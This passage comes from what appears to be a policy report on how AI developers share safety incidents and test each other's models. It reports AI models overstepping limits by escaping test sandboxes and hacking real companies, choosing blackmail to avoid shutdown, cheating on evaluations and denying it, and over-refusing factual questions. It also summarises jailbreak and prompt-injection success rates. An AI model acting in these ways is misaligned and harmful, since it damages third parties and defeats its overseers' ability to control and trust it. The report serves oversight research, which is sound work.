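In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared information of these kinds, from security flaws and collections of jailbreaks to better safety procedures. The Forum had also used the agreement to write guidance and assemble test data on biology and cybersecurity requests that could serve good or bad ends. It planned to try sharing with developers outside the Forum, to open channels to governments if needed, and to pass on tools too sensitive to publish.

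The update gives no numbers, so readers cannot tell how many warnings members sent, how many companies sent them, or whether the warnings led to any fixes. Members have good reason to keep jailbreaks secret, but that does not justify withholding a count of them. The leukaemia doctors' first progress report counted even the patients the group considered ineligible.

A second document followed on 12 May, the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). It says that sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms", but does not name one. Its main purpose is to separate three activities that people often confuse:

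- Information sharing is a continuing exchange of findings and warnings among developers, researchers and governments.
- Incident reporting is formal notice to a public authority that a defined event has happened, usually because a law requires it.
- Incident response is the work of stopping an incident, limiting the damage and recovering from it.

The Forum argues that near misses mostly belong in the first channel, because companies would tell rivals less about them if they then had to report them to a regulator. This is reasonable, but it also suits the Forum's members, which are the companies that would be regulated.

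The agreement does address one commercial worry, that a member's sales team could use a rival's disclosure to win customers. Members may use what they learn only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving their evaluations or detecting attacks.

Companies also publish some of the misuse they detect. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals and others who tried to misuse its models between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic passed intelligence to authorities and industry partners "where appropriate", which leaves Anthropic to decide when to share.

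### Break-ins during tests

Before releasing a model, developers test how well it can hack, often with a capture-the-flag exercise in which the model must break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The exercise normally runs in a sandbox, a set of computers cut off from the outside world, and the developer switches off some of the safeguards used in the customer version.

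OpenAI's models got out of such a sandbox by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. In the other cases, the testing company Irregular ran exercises for several developers on machines that had internet access by mistake.

OpenAI and Anthropic have published detailed accounts of incidents. OpenAI (2026) first described its case on 21 July and published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) in August. Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) in July and added an assessment of why its models behaved as they did in September.

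Meta and Google have said much less. The dates of their incidents come from Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Kerns's *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (2026) and The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). Constantin's *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (2026) describes Irregular's part, and ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* covers OpenAI's separate case with Irregular.

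| Date in 2026 | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems. Anthropic finds out in August | Anthropic |
| April | The earliest of three more incidents involving Claude models | Anthropic |
| May | Google's Gemini models get into three companies' systems | Kerns |
| 12–26 May | OpenAI's agents start leaving one another messages in a shared software store, and one reaches the internet | OpenAI |
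| 5–8 July | After an outage, OpenAI's security team rebuilds the store. Tests resume and agents get out again | OpenAI |
| 11–12 July | The agents break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data | OpenAI |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an intrusion | OpenAI |
| 19–21 July | An alert leads OpenAI to its own agents. It tells Hugging Face and the public | OpenAI |
| 23–24 July | Anthropic searches its test records and finds three incidents | Anthropic |
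| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular and contacts the affected organisations | Anthropic |
| Late July | Irregular tells four developers, including Google and Meta | Constantin |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its findings | Anthropic |
| 4 August | OpenAI reports a separate incident in tests run by Irregular | ComplexDiscovery |
| 5 August | Meta confirms that one of its models hacked a company | Reuters |
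| 9 September | Anthropic adds the January incident and revises its explanation | Anthropic |
| By 19 September | Google confirms the May incidents | The Irish Times |

One company's disclosure clearly led another to search its own records. Anthropic says OpenAI's post prompted its review, which began two days later. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had known about the open connection before then. The evidence suggests that Irregular's warning in late July prompted the discoveries at Meta and Google, so those probably also resulted indirectly from OpenAI's post.

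Once somebody looked, the warning reached four developers in about ten days, far faster than the nuclear industry's alert about the Brunswick shutdown. The long delay came before that, when Anthropic's January incident went unnoticed in its records for about seven months. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by 30 July had not noticed anything either.

In late May, one OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. The people who handled the July outage did not understand what those messages meant, so they fixed the software and restarted the tests. A short near-miss report in May might have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. It might also have led other developers to check their records seven weeks sooner, though nobody can know whether they would have responded to a near miss as they did to a scandal.

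Anthropic's July account does not mention the Frontier Model Forum. Members may also have exchanged warnings privately, but the Forum's three categories fit this kind of event poorly. A model's hacking ability is a capability of concern, while a contractor's badly configured test is neither a capability nor a threat, and it is a vulnerability only in the test. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page still lists the same three categories, and its latest entry is the May document.

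Public disclosure was uneven. Google learned of its incidents at the end of July, decided they did not need announcing, and confirmed them only after *The Wall Street Journal* reported them. Heather Adkins, a security executive at Google, told reporters that "the model acted appropriately" because it had taken no information from any of the three companies, apparently after identifying their systems as the wrong ones. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta had promised a full retrospective, but Meta had not released one when ComplexDiscovery compared the cases in August.

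### What the accounts show together

Models at both OpenAI and Anthropic exceeded their permitted limits when they were stuck. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in its test (22 per cent), but those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. At Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target and attacked a real company instead. An internal research model also failed to reach its target and searched elsewhere, and an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into other systems after it tried and failed to abandon its task.

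OpenAI and Anthropic separately drew much the same lesson. OpenAI now rewards models in training for recognising a broken task and stopping. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers to confirm that each task has a solution before they set it. A registry could have recorded, for every developer's incidents, whether the model could have solved the task within the rules, and so shown whether the pattern also held at Meta and Google.

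Pooled cases could also mislead if related incidents are counted as independent evidence about frontier models. Four developers had the same failure in one year, but Irregular says the incidents in its tests at all four were one issue. It told Reuters that Meta's was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed, according to The Nightly's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing* (2026). A registry therefore has to record which cases share a contractor.

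In the Opus 4.7 incident, Irregular had given its fictional company a name that a real company was using, and the same thing happened in Google's test. The two models may have been given the same exercise and attacked the same company. A registry office that held the companies' names in confidence could check whether they did.

Other failures from the same summer had different causes. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had deliberately given its agents internet access, and some of them misused it. AISI's *Incident Report* describes sustained action against real people and organisations. A separate firm found that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, had fetched a test's answers from a public website that the sandbox allowed it to reach. ComplexDiscovery warns against treating all these incidents as repeats of the same escape.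 Tighter sandboxes would help with failures like OpenAI's, but they would not have helped in AISI's case because the agents were meant to have internet access.

### What the law requires

California, New York and the European Union have adopted laws that require AI developers to report incidents to officials. None of the three laws gives other developers a right to see the reports.

| Law | Who reports | What | To whom, and how fast | Do rivals learn of it? |
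|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days. A suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | Only through an anonymised yearly summary, starting in 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Developers of frontier models | Much the same | The state, within 72 hours | Not directly |
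| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | Providers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" | Serious incidents | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities, without undue delay. The code sets limits of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Not directly. Officials must protect confidential information |

California's definition would probably have missed most of the test break-ins. It covers certain failures that kill or injure someone, and catastrophes, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, if this materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. No account of the 2026 cases mentions an injury. Lawyers could argue either way about whether the deception clause fits OpenAI's agents, but it plainly does not fit Gemini.

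The EU's code is broader and gives companies five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches. It is less clear whether the reporting duty covers a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The code also binds only companies that sign it, and Meta declined to.

The United States has no equivalent federal duty. A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary framework for early government access to new models. In a letter to Meta that August, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called for federal testing standards and disclosure obligations, and described misconfigured sandboxes as "unacceptable when the stakes are this high".

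### A registry record

A pooled registry would sit between the Forum's private exchange and these legal duties. Members would file a standard record of every incident, including those too minor for the law to require a report, and the registry's office would share the lessons with all members. The table shows a possible record, filled in for the incident that worried Anthropic most, using both accounts of it.

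| Field | Rule | Entry for Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Case definition | An AI system affected something outside its permitted limits, or would have done if a safeguard or luck had not prevented it | The model published a malicious software package on the public internet during an exercise meant to be offline |
| Severity | One score for the consequences and another for the behaviour | Consequences: serious. Fifteen outside systems ran the package, and the model got into a security company's database. Behaviour: serious. It carried on despite strong evidence that the systems were real |
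| Model and setting | Version, safeguards in place, purpose of the run, and who built the test | Mythos 5, with its safety training but without the filters that released models carry, in a hacking exercise built by Irregular |
| Denominator | The number of runs in which the same thing could have happened | One run, among 141,006 in the first search. The office would also need the number with a working internet connection |
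| Cause | Facts first and explanation later, with every revision kept | 30 July: a badly configured test, and a model that took real systems for simulated ones. 9 September: also biased reasoning and recklessness |
| Remedy | What changed, and evidence that it works | Monitors that block escapes in real time, and checks on every sandbox before use. In a reconstruction, newer models did serious harm about 30 per cent of the time, against 80 for Mythos 5 |
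| Anonymity | The office knows the names, and members see codes | Developer A, testing company B |
| Deadline | First facts within 72 hours of discovery, cause within 60 days | Found on 24 July, affected organisations contacted on 27 July, revised cause after 47 days |

The definition of an incident has to exclude misbehaviour that a test provokes on purpose and keeps within its limits, or every successful red-teaming session would count. It should include Google's case, in which the models took nothing but did enter three companies' systems, because a registry exists to collect events that a single company might think too small to mention.

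A registry would need separate severity scores for harm and for the model's conduct, because the two don't always go together. In July Anthropic said that Opus 4.7 had caused the most serious impact, since it took credentials and accessed several hundred rows of a real company's data. According to the September account, Opus 4.7 had also deleted records, but Mythos 5 was the greater worry because of how it had reasoned. Conduct is also hard to score from a single run. The internal research model stopped its attack after identifying its target as real, which looked reassuring in July, but when Anthropic reran it from points in the same incident, it usually continued the attack.

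The deadline has two parts because early explanations are often wrong. The Forum warned in its May document that short time limits can force companies to report a cause before they know it. Anthropic, for example, admitted in September that it had relied too heavily on what the model wrote about its own beliefs, partly because it wanted to publish quickly. But the basic facts were ready within three days, and another developer needed only those to start searching.

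Someone independent should also check the entries, just as the hospitals' central panels re-examine tumour samples. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents, which has two entries for Meta's case. OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) says that no damage occurred. OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) says that the model altered another company's systems and counts this as harm to property. Both summaries are labelled "AI generated", and Meta had not confirmed that its model altered anything. AI Incident Database's *Muse Spark 1.1* describes the same event more carefully, as something that "reportedly" happened. Anyone who added up these entries would count one incident three times.

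METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, is currently the closest thing to a central panel. It investigated OpenAI's case with Redwood Research, another research group, and has signed an agreement to investigate Anthropic's four cases, with access to staff and to records from outside the period of the incidents. One reviewer can therefore judge two rivals' cases by the same standard, but only because each company chose to invite it.

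### Choosing the denominator

The denominator, meaning the number of runs or transcripts searched, would be the most troublesome field in the registry. Anthropic's first search found six bad runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. That search had missed some records, so in August Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts of many kinds. By then it had found seven bad runs, or about one in 69 million. The British institute reported a far higher rate. Its agents took unsanctioned action in 10 of 122 runs, or 8 per cent, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*.

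All three rates are correct, though the highest is more than five million times the lowest. Most of the 481 million transcripts did not involve hacking a live target, while every British run gave an agent a hacking task and an open connection. A rate is informative only if its denominator counts runs in which the failure was possible.

The institute's count by model has a similar gap. The institute traced 17 of 19 unsanctioned actions to Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but a fair comparison also depends on how many of the 122 runs each model had and whether a few runs produced most of the actions.

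Hospitals avoid this problem by registering each child before treatment starts. Developers could do the same with high-risk tests. Before each batch of runs, software would log the model, the tester, the safeguards in place and whether the machines could reach the internet. This would take little effort, and it would stop a company from later choosing a denominator that makes its results look better. The check on internet access might also have caught Irregular's mistake before any model found it.

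Everyday use is harder to count. A developer knows how many messages its customers send but often doesn't know what those customers are trying to do, and the message count is commercially sensitive. Members might agree to report ranges, or to give exact figures only to the registry's office.

### Lawsuits and dangerous details

A company's lawyers would probably object first that an incident report is a written admission of fault. The organisations that the models broke into might sue, and a report stating the cause and the missed warnings would help them. ComplexDiscovery notes that outsiders don't know how contracts between developers and testing firms divide liability. It adds that American companies may have to preserve relevant logs once a lawsuit is likely, and that courts reserve their heaviest penalties for those who destroy logs to keep them from the other side.

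The registry could protect the report without protecting the company from the consequences of the incident. Lawyers for an injured party could still demand the original logs and question staff, as they can today, but they could not use the registry's record or the discussion of it. Members could agree to this by contract, much as nuclear companies agree not to use their institute's reports in lawsuits. But a contract does not bind an outsider who sues, so full protection would need a law.

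A member should have to notify anyone affected by an incident before it can claim confidentiality for its report, because several organisations learned of the break-ins only when Anthropic told them. The fear of lawsuits is also easy to overstate, since OpenAI and Anthropic published long, unflattering accounts under their own names and neither mentions having any special protection.

The other objection is that a registry would teach people how to attack. For many incidents, the useful lesson can be shared without helping attackers. After Irregular's mistake, for example, other developers needed to know only that their sealed tests might have a live internet connection. The record that members see can stay at that level of detail, while the office keeps technical details in a separate file and releases them only to those who need them to fix something.

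Sharing details of unpatched software flaws needs more care. In its first post, OpenAI said that its models had exploited a previously unknown flaw and that it had told the product's maker, but it left out the product's name, which it added a week later. Anthropic published one lightly redacted transcript and held back others to protect the organisations involved.

Jailbreaks are the hardest case, because the dangerous wording is what another developer needs to test its own model. That wording would have to stay in something like the Forum's confidential channel, with only a count and a general description in the registry. The technical files would also be worth stealing, and after 2026 the office would have to assume that a member's own model might steal them.

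## What do developers learn by testing each other's models?

Cross-testing might find some failures before they hurt anyone, whereas a registry collects failures that have already happened. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in June and early July 2025 and published their results together on 27 August. They wanted to expose blind spots in their own testing, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*.

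### The exchange of 2025

OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, which powered ChatGPT at the time. All six models were already public. OpenAI reached the Claude models through Anthropic's public API, which any customer's software can use to send requests to a model. Both companies relaxed some safeguards that work outside the model, because these would have interfered with the tests.

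The companies had no common protocol, and each used its existing tests with few changes. OpenAI tested whether a model obeys its operator when a user pushes against the rules, whether it resists jailbreaks, whether it invents facts, and whether it schemes, for instance by breaking a promise and then lying about it. Anthropic focused more on long conversations in strange situations. A summary of its report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, describes automated agents, built on Claude, that held thousands of simulated conversations with the models. A separate agent investigated each model 50 times, for about 100 turns each time, and researchers built fictional scenarios by hand.

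| Test | Tester | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a password secret | OpenAI | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored perfectly |
| Obeying the operator over the user | OpenAI | The Claude models did best, slightly ahead of o3 |
| Jailbreaks: 60 forbidden questions in about 20 versions each | OpenAI | o3, o4-mini and both Claude models resisted well; GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did worse |
| Factual questions without web access | OpenAI | The Claude models refused up to 70 per cent; o3 and o4-mini answered far more and made more errors |
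| Scheming in 13 scenarios | OpenAI | o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates |
| Helping with serious misuse | Anthropic | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing than o3 or the Claude models |
| Sycophancy (flattering users or endorsing their false beliefs) | Anthropic | Some in every model except o3 |
| Blackmail to avoid being shut down | Anthropic | Every model would try it, given a strong motive and a clear opportunity |
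| Subtle sabotage | Anthropic | The Claude models succeeded most often, mainly because they were more capable agents |
| Refusing without good reason | Anthropic | o3 in about 4 per cent of extreme cases, Sonnet 4 in under 1 per cent |

The o4-mini results are the best argument for a second tester. The model did well on OpenAI's jailbreak test, but in Anthropic's simulated conversations it was among the models that gave detailed help with drug synthesis, bioweapons and planning terrorist attacks, often after little more than a direct request. Anyone who saw only the first result would have thought the model safer than it was. Press accounts of o4-mini's results differ. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* puts it with o3 among the reassuring models, but the summary quotes Anthropic naming it among those more willing to help with misuse.

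Anthropic had not expected GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 to be so permissive, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic and Openai's Own Safety Tests*. A milder test surprised OpenAI. In it, the model plays a maths tutor who must not give away the answer. Sonnet 4 with its reasoning switched off, so that it answered without first working through the problem in writing, beat Opus 4 with reasoning on by a wide margin. Sonnet 4 and o3 were the two best tutors, but o3 was easier to sway with appeals to authority or kindness, and Sonnet 4 with claims that the rules had changed.

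OpenAI learned less about its own models than one might expect. It wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched problems it was already working on. But it valued Anthropic's more unusual scenarios, such as those on whistleblowing and "bizarre behavior", because its own tests did not cover them. OpenAI had launched GPT-5 by the time the reports came out, so outsiders were reading about models the company had already begun to replace.

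### Refusals, wrong answers and home advantage

Two companies' models are hard to rank on factual tests, even when the numbers are clear. In one test, the models had to answer short questions from memory. The Claude models often declined, while the OpenAI models nearly always tried. Opus 4 refused 62 per cent of the questions on music and entertainment and got half of the rest right, or about 19 correct and 19 wrong answers per 100 questions. Sonnet 4 refused 81 per cent and got a quarter of the rest right, or about 5 correct and 14 wrong. On history, both refused only a third of the questions.

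OpenAI interpreted the refusals as a sign that the Claude models can detect their own uncertainty. This is only partly convincing, because the ratio of right to wrong answers in OpenAI's own results was roughly the same for o3 and the two Claude models. If the Claude models had mainly declined questions they would have got wrong, their remaining answers should have been more reliable than o3's, unless they would have answered fewer questions correctly to begin with.

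Which behaviour is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose half of all attempted answers are right. A model that refuses 70 questions in 100 gives 15 right answers and 15 wrong ones, and a model that refuses none gives 50 of each. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the two models are equally useful. If it does more harm, the cautious model is better. The test also excluded web search, which most people would use for such questions. OpenAI noted that the questions are almost trivial for current models with web search.

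OpenAI's attacks were also tailored to OpenAI's models. To test obedience to the operator, OpenAI took conversations in which human red-teamers had broken particular models and replayed them word for word to the others. Nobody adapted these attacks to Claude, so its good score is less impressive than it looks. Most of the scheming scenarios likewise came from work on OpenAI's smaller reasoning models, though the two companies' models performed almost the same on them.

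OpenAI ran each of the 13 scheming scenarios 100 times per model. If results from repeated runs of the same scenario have a correlation of 0.30, each model's 1,300 runs provide about as much information as 42 independent ones. Some models wrote in their reasoning that the situation might be a test, so they may have behaved better than they otherwise would.

Both companies had trouble with grading. OpenAI's automatic grader scored the Claude models below o3 on resisting jailbreaks, but staff who read the answers concluded that most of the gap came from grading errors. In one case, a landlord asked how to disguise discrimination against tenants. The grader passed Sonnet 4, which refused bluntly, but failed Opus 4, which listed legitimate ways to screen tenants and landlords' duties under fair housing law. Anthropic used Claude models to summarise and score most of its results, which may have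 introduced bias. Its test software also departed from OpenAI's advice on using the API, which may have put OpenAI's reasoning models at a disadvantage.

### No known repeat in 2026

In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had nearly agreed to test each other's models again, this time under a binding contract. According to a Chinese summary, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, the companies and their lawyers had discussed the deal earlier in the year. Each company would have had API access only to the other's released models, and each promised not to keep the other's data. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, relays a report that the companies then abandoned the deal "for unknown reasons".

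No completed repeat is publicly known, between these two companies or any others, though developers could have run one privately. *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) reported OpenAI's mid-September statement that it had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, but that is not evidence that they tested each other's models. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) was closer to cross-testing. It documented frontier models sabotaging code and assisting fraud, among other failures, and its researchers came from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere. However, it was a research project rather than an exchange, and nobody described it as giving rivals the right to test Anthropic's models in return.

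### Two thousand attackers and 22 models

Developers can also pool red-teaming through a public competition. Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, ran one with the UK AI Security Institute from 8 March to 6 April 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among the sponsors. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the results.

Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking 22 models from eight developers, including several models that were not yet public. The models acted as agents in 44 simulated settings, such as handling medical records or shopping for a customer. Entrants did not know which model they were facing. They made about 1.8 million attempts, or about 900 each, and more than 62,000 succeeded. The prizes came to less than three dollars per success, which is cheap by the standards of professional security testing.

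About 3.4 per cent of attempts succeeded. The organisers preferred to count by session, which could contain several attempts, and this gave a rate of 12.7 per cent. The session rate was 5.7 per cent when the attacker messaged the model directly and 27.1 per cent for indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page or an email. Claude models were the most resistant overall, but every model repeatedly produced every kind of forbidden behaviour the organisers had targeted.

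AI judges made the first decision on each claimed success, and entrants could appeal to human experts from the British institute and its American counterpart. This arrangement is closer to the hospitals' central review than anything in the 2025 exchange, where each company graded its rival's models.

The organisers then tried attacks that had worked on one model against the others. Three patterns emerged:

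- Attacks that beat a robust model usually worked on weaker ones too.
- Models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses.
- Some models fell to attacks from almost anywhere, while others resisted most of them.

With only small changes, one attack worked for 45 to 58 per cent of the target behaviours on three of Google's Gemini models, and for 33 per cent on two models from Cohere and Meta. The organisers also tried 4,700 of the best attacks on 19 models, two of which had not been in the competition. Depending on the model, a single attempt succeeded for 20 to 60 per cent of the behaviours, and within ten attempts most models had failed on nearly all of them. These rates are much higher than in the competition because the organisers had picked attacks that already worked, so the rates are a poor guide to how an ordinary attacker would fare.

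Developers have a strong reason to share what they find, because the transfer results show that a flaw in one company's model is often a flaw in another's. But if attacks transfer mainly from robust models to weaker ones, the developer with the best defences supplies the most useful warnings and gets less in return.

More competitions followed. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model from the developer Reflection, lists rounds of a Gray Swan contest on indirect prompt injection in late 2025, early 2026, April, June, July and August. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind again took part as partners. Reflection and other developers have also sponsored a three-week contest with larger prizes, which Reflection calls the largest and most realistic so far. Repeating the contests matters more than the size of any one round, because the results soon go out of date.

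### How many flaws did both teams miss?

Suppose two teams test the same model separately. The first finds 40 flaws and the second finds 30, with 12 found by both. Together they have found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 flaws. They can use the overlap to estimate how many flaws the model has in total, including those neither team found.

The second team's 30 flaws serve as a sample. The first team had already found 12 of them, or 40 per cent. If it also found 40 per cent of all the flaws in the model, then its 40 flaws are 40 per cent of the total, which must be 100. In general,

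total ≈ (first team's count × second team's count) / number shared = (40 × 30) / 12 = 100

So about 42 flaws remain that neither team has found. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark some, release them, and count how many marked fish turn up in the next catch. The estimate is rough because the two teams found only 12 of the same flaws. The usual correction for small samples gives 97 flaws in total, with a 95 per cent interval from about 65 to 129.

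The method assumes that the second team is equally likely to find a flaw whether or not the first team found it. If the teams think alike, they will find more of the same flaws, and the estimate will be too low. For example, a model might have 200 flaws, but both teams know how to look for the same 100 and would not think of the rest. The teams could still find 40 and 30 flaws, with 12 in common, and estimate that there are 100 in total and 42 remaining, when 142 actually remain. If the teams had instead divided the work and searched in different places, they would have found too few of the same flaws, and the estimate would be too high.

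OpenAI remarked that Anthropic's findings mostly matched its own priorities. If the two teams were independent, heavy overlap would suggest that few serious flaws were left to find. But safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic read much of the same work, and some had recently written a paper together, so they may have missed the same flaws. A crowd of 2,000 strangers is probably a better second team than a rival laboratory, at least for flaws that can be found without special access.

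The estimate also depends on how reviewers decide that two flaws are the same. If a strict reviewer accepted only 6 of the 12 matches, the estimate would double to 200 with no new testing. Developers using the method would need a single panel to match the lists, and the panel would need to define a match before seeing them. Developers could also plant known flaws in a test model and count how many each team finds, although planted flaws may be easier to spot than natural ones.

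### Should a developer let a rival in?

The companies might go easy on each other. Ehsan warns that two dominant developers could certify each other's models, which would keep smaller competitors out without improving safety much. The 2025 reports do not look like that. Anthropic rated o3 better behaved than its own Opus 4 on most measures, and OpenAI corrected its jailbreak scores in Claude's favour. Both companies also published unfavourable findings about the other's models. But each chose its own tests and wrote its own conclusions, and two reports are little evidence. If the companies listed their tests in advance and published every result, outsiders could at least see whether either had left something out.

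A developer might also publish its results to embarrass a rival. IBTimes UK named both companies in a headline reporting that the tests had revealed models helping to plan terror attacks and attempting blackmail. Publishing simultaneously gives each company some protection, since both have something to lose. It works less well between a large company and a small one, or when only one model does badly.

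Lawyers worry about liability. Elon Musk, who proposed similar cross-testing in 2026, said that "the liability in that case would be enormous" if a company released a model after a rival had raised a red flag. That risk benefits the public because it gives the company a strong reason to fix the problem before release, but it also gives the company's lawyers a reason not to sign. Ehsan concludes that voluntary cross-testing is unstable, since a developer that stays out avoids creating a record of warnings, and that only a rule for all developers would solve this. He may be right, but the 2025 exchange took place without such a rule, and nobody has said publicly why the 2026 deal failed.

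The most serious objection is that testers learn about their rival's product. They see what the model can do and where its safeguards fail, and they could use its answers to train a cheaper copy, a practice called distillation. Trust between Anthropic and OpenAI was already low in 2025. On 1 August, between the tests and the joint publication, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude because OpenAI's engineers had used Anthropic's coding tool ahead of the launch of GPT-5 (Crouse, 2025, *Claude API Controversy*). Anthropic called this use a breach of its terms of service, which forbid using Claude to build a competing product.

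The 2025 exchange probably revealed little, because any customer could already query the same models, though not with the safeguards relaxed. The draft deal of 2026 would also have covered only released models. This limit protects trade secrets, but a rival then finds a dangerous flaw only after customers, and perhaps attackers, have the model. Gray Swan's competition shows a possible way to test models earlier. Developers let strangers attack several unreleased models through the organiser, which hid the models' names. A rival's experts might recognise a model from its answers, so hiding the names would protect less against them, but an organiser could also limit the number of queries and keep the transcripts.

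## Can AI developers use the same safety evaluations?

After the 2025 exchange, OpenAI and Anthropic could not compare their scores directly, because each had used its own tests. Developers could share a test of something narrow and countable, such as how often an agent cheats, but they would have to agree on how to run it as well as on the questions, because small changes in procedure can change the score a lot. Newer models also often recognise when they are being tested, and some behave better when they do.

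### What has to be the same

| Setting | What can go wrong if it differs |
|---|---|
| Model version | A developer may update a model and keep its public name |
| Tools | An agent with web access can look up the answer |
| Safeguards | Outside filters stop requests that the model itself would answer |
| Prompts | One added sentence can cut cheating sharply |
| Number of attempts | More attempts give a model more chances to fail |
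| Computing budget | A model with more time to reason can finish harder tasks, including dangerous ones |
| Grader | A lenient grader passes answers that a strict one fails |
| Stopping rule | Testers who can stop or repeat a test at will can choose the result |

Two accurate safety scores can mislead when they are based on different numbers of attempts. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety scores, puts the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets a model to help with chemical weapons at 1.4 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Over ten attempts, that is about 13 per cent for Astra and 44 per cent for Neon. If OpenAI reported the risk over ten attempts and Google the risk from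 one, Astra would look more than twice as vulnerable as Neon, even though it is more resistant. Real attempts are not independent, so the true ten-attempt figures would differ, but they would still be higher than the single-attempt figures.

A loose stopping rule can do as much damage. Suppose a model fails once in 100 runs on average. It has about a 5 per cent chance of completing 300 runs without a failure. If its developer may run five such batches and report only the best, the chance of reporting no failures rises to about 22 per cent.

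Testers also need to report the safeguards and tools alongside the score. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs at the British institute, or 21 per cent. The institute had given the model internet access, and the cybersecurity safeguards used in Anthropic's general-release models were off. The rate is therefore weak evidence of how the version most customers use would behave. With only 43 runs, the true rate under the test conditions could be between about 11 and 35 per cent.

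The institute's total was 10 bad runs in 122. If that total includes those 43 runs, the other models had one bad run in 79, so Mythos 5 behaved much worse than they did in this test.

### The same answers, two different scores

In *Every Model Cheats* (2026), Michael Kouremetis of the security company Dreadnode measured how much cheating inflates scores on a hacking test. The study ran 22 models on 23 tasks under three versions of the instructions, for a total of 1,518 runs. With the ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5 per cent of the tasks on average. An audit found that 37.1 per cent of those passes involved cheating. Some models had searched the web for published solutions, and others had read the answer from files on the testing system. Without the cheated passes, the average fell to 26.1 per cent, and some models' scores had been up to five times too high.

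Two laboratories could score the same runs at 41.5 and 26.1 per cent if one checked only the final answer and the other also checked how the model reached it.

The instructions also affected how often models cheated. Kouremetis first told the models to solve the tasks legitimately and not to search for solutions, then added a list of forbidden methods and a warning that cheats would fail. The rate of cheating fell from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent. Even under the strictest version, eight models still passed tasks by cheating, and some cheating moved from web searches to probing the testing system. Four models cheated more after a warning, though this could partly be luck. Each model had only 23 runs under each version, so one extra case of cheating moves its rate by more than four percentage points.

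Asking a model whether it cheated is not a good substitute for an audit. When the British institute tested five frontier models on hacking tasks, all five cheated and most denied it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

### Governments run the same test

Government institutes have tried running common tests at several sites. In 2024 they formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

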